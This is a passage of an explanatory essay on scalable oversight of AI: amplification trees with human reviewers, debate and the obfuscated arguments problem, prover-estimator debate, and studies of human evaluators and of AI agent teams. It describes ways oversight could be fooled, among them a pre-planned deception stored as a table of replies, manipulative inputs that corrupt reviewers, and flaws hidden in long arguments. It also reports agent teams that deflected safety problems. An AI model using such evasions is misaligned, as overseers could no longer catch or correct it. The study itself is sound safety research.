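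That is hard to combine with limits on what people may read. Christiano doesn't expect a tree to be universal if its members can read anything, because complicated inputs are likely to make them behave badly. But he also points out that limits take away knowledge people can use only on large inputs, as the translation example showed. We know things that such a tree couldn't, so we wouldn't always side with it. He suggests judging the tree from the point of view of someone who also lacks that knowledge. We would then need a reason to think this more limited point of view is good enough to keep us safe, and he calls the problem "definitely subtle".

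The overseer may also need a powerful search, which in one version considers every possible piece of advice up to a certain length and picks the most informative one. This looks very much like the kind of search Udell's rulebook forbids, and it could turn up advice that convinces the reviewers for bad reasons. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that the definition doesn't exclude this, since we would trust an overseer whose arguments convinced us even if they were invalid. He believed that Christiano hoped to prevent it with reading limits and reviews. If so, the overseer and the reviews depend on each other.

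Hubinger also raised the possibility that a system might plan a deception in advance and store the results as a table of replies. The table itself doesn't seem to contain any knowledge of deception, so even a universal overseer might find nothing wrong with it unless it examined how the table was made. The same problem would arise if a larger tree had designed a small set of standard answers, because reviewers who saw only people looking up the answers would have no reason to object.

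Shah wrote that he didn't understand the 2019 proposal very well and wanted a concrete example of a harmful computation running on top of people who were each secure. Wei Dai said he had tried to read it but didn't have time to work out why it was supposed to be safe. Few people seem to have checked the argument, though these two responses don't show that it is wrong.

### Whether reviewers can keep up

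Some lines of research lead towards inputs that corrupt people, and reviewers try to prevent this. According to Udell, Christiano is optimistic mainly because he expects the reviewers to have the advantage. They look for problems deliberately, while most of the corrupting inputs turn up by accident, so the reviewers should get more out of each hour of work. As the tree grows, it meets more dangerous inputs but also has more reviewers, and their advantage should grow with it.

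This argument works well for threats that somebody stumbles on during research. It doesn't help much against a rival who plants the threat, because the rival is also working on purpose and may have more computing power. Selection falls between these two cases. Nobody plans it, but among 10¹⁰⁰ people it could be far stronger than the natural selection that produced humans, as Shah noted in his summary of Christiano's proposal. At that scale, it may find weaknesses as well as a deliberate process would.

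Udell estimates that reviewing would roughly double the labor, which for the example tree means about 2.2 million people and 278 working years. This is a modest amount of labor if reviewing works, but the estimate allows for only one reviewer per node, who takes as long as the original worker and whom nobody checks. In Christiano's version, the reviewers answer two questions and can consult trees of their own, and the check is repeated three times.

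More reviewers won't help if they all share the weakness they are looking for. Copies of the researcher who gave in to the theorem prover review his transcript, which contains the proof.

Reviewers have some advantages over the researcher. They expect the text to be hostile, and they only have to say that something is wrong, not decide what to do about the grid. But the proof could just as easily contain a threat against anyone who objects to the transcript.

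To avoid reading such a proof, Saunders suggested first having two AI systems debate whether an input was too manipulative for a person to look at, with a human judge deciding. A commenter on Udell's paper thought this led back to the original problem, because a debater wins by convincing the judge by whatever means work. The judge would be safer than someone who read the whole input, but only if the debaters didn't quote the worst parts.

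### A flaw that nobody can find

Debate has a weakness even when nobody can corrupt the judge. On the podcast AXRP (2021), the researcher Beth Barnes explained that a win is evidence for an answer only if the losing side raised all the relevant criticisms. Similarly, a review that finds no problems is evidence that the reasoning is sound only if the reviewers would have found a problem had there been one.

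In 2020, Barnes and Christiano described the obfuscated arguments problem. Someone gives a large argument for a false conclusion, and neither that person nor a well-intentioned critic can tell which step is wrong.

Suppose someone claims that 181,429, the number Harry tried to factor with his time machine, is prime because none of the 82 primes up to 425 divides it. Exactly one of these 82 steps is false, since 397 × 457 = 181,429, and a critic can find it in an afternoon. For a number 600 digits long, there are far too many steps to check. A quick test can still show that the number isn't prime, but it doesn't reveal the factors, so the critic knows that a step is wrong but can't say which.

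If the critic says only that there is a mistake somewhere, the judge can't tell whether that is true, because a dishonest critic could say the same about any correct argument too long to check. The judge must then either believe such objections and reject good arguments, or ignore them and accept bad ones. With prime numbers, the judge could run the quick test too, but most questions have no test like that.

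Barnes and Christiano thought this might seriously limit both debate and iterated amplification. The transcript of the root's reply covers the work of more than a million people, so the reviewers have to divide it among themselves. Suppose the tree concludes that the grid controller is safe because each of a million combinations of settings is safe, but one of them isn't. If the reviewers have time to check 1,000 combinations at random, they have a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the bad one, and any reviewer who doesn't find it can honestly report that their part looks fine.

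Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a solution in 2025, called prover-estimator debate. In this version, the critic doesn't have to find the flaw:

1. One AI system, the prover, splits its claim into smaller claims.
2. The other system, the estimator, gives the probability that each of these is true.
3. The prover has to pick one of the estimates and argue that it is too high or too low.
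4. The debate moves on to that smaller claim, and the process repeats until a person can judge what is left.

An estimator that suspects the whole argument is wrong can therefore spread its doubt over the steps. If the prover doesn't know where the mistake is either, it has trouble showing which estimate is wrong. The three researchers proved that this game rewards honesty once neither side can do better by changing its strategy, even if the two systems have similar computing power. In earlier versions of debate, a dishonest system could force an honest one to solve an impossibly hard problem to win.

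The proof assumes that arguments are stable, which roughly means their conclusions don't depend on tiny changes in the estimates. The argument about the controller isn't stable. If the estimator gives each of the million combinations a 99.9999 per cent chance of being safe and treats them as independent, the chance that all of them are safe is only about 37 per cent. Even if every combination is safe, each estimate is too low by just one in a million, an error the prover can hardly demonstrate.

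Without stability, a dishonest prover still gains nothing, but an honest one may fail to convince anyone. That is safer than the reverse, though users who want an answer about their power grid may not get one. The result also depends on training both systems until they play close to their best, and on a person judging the last small claims correctly, which someone faced with a threat or a compelling warning might not do.

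### Whether people notice mistakes

In two experiments published in 2025, Gabriel Recchia and colleagues asked people to evaluate answers from an AI system that they knew was usually but not always right. None of the simple kinds of help they tried made people more accurate overall. In the first experiment, seeing arguments for both possible answers did help when the system was wrong. In the second, people researched the questions online and became more confident in the system's answers, even the wrong ones.

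This looks like confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence for what you already believe. That is a reason to prefer Christiano's first question, since a reviewer who has to find the best argument against a transcript can't just look for reasons to approve it. But reviewers in a tree would have even more reason to expect good work than the participants did, because the author is a copy of themselves. Recchia and colleagues also re-examined earlier, more encouraging results and concluded that human judges had probably done well partly because they knew things the models didn't. A reviewer who is a copy of the author doesn't start with that advantage.

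Reviewers would also rarely see a bad transcript. If one node in a million is corrupted, the example tree contains about one. If reviewers wrongly object to 1 per cent of honest work, they will also reject about 11,000 honest replies. Taking a majority vote of three reviewers would reduce these false rejections to about 330, but only if the reviewers make their mistakes independently, which copies of one person often won't. After thousands of false alarms, designers would be tempted to tell reviewers to object less often, which would make the one corrupted reply more likely to get through.

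A tree's design also has to specify who is responsible for raising objections. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan and colleagues studied why teams of AI agents can act less safely than a single agent. On software and consulting tasks, they traced much of the difference to diffusion of responsibility, where each member leaves a problem for someone else. Agents in teams checked less, and more often ignored or deflected problems. Letting them talk in a group chat or criticise one another's work didn't reliably help. Teams became safer when one agent was named safety lead, or when a coordinator published a safety specification for everyone.

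These were ordinary teams with no attackers, so the results provide little evidence about threats. But they are evidence against relying on every node to ask whether its question is safe, since a node with 15 minutes can easily assume that its parent has already checked. They give more support to having some copies do nothing but review. A safety specification would be harder to use in the tree. If each person may read only about ten words, the specification has to fit into those ten words along with the question, or someone has to split it up as well.
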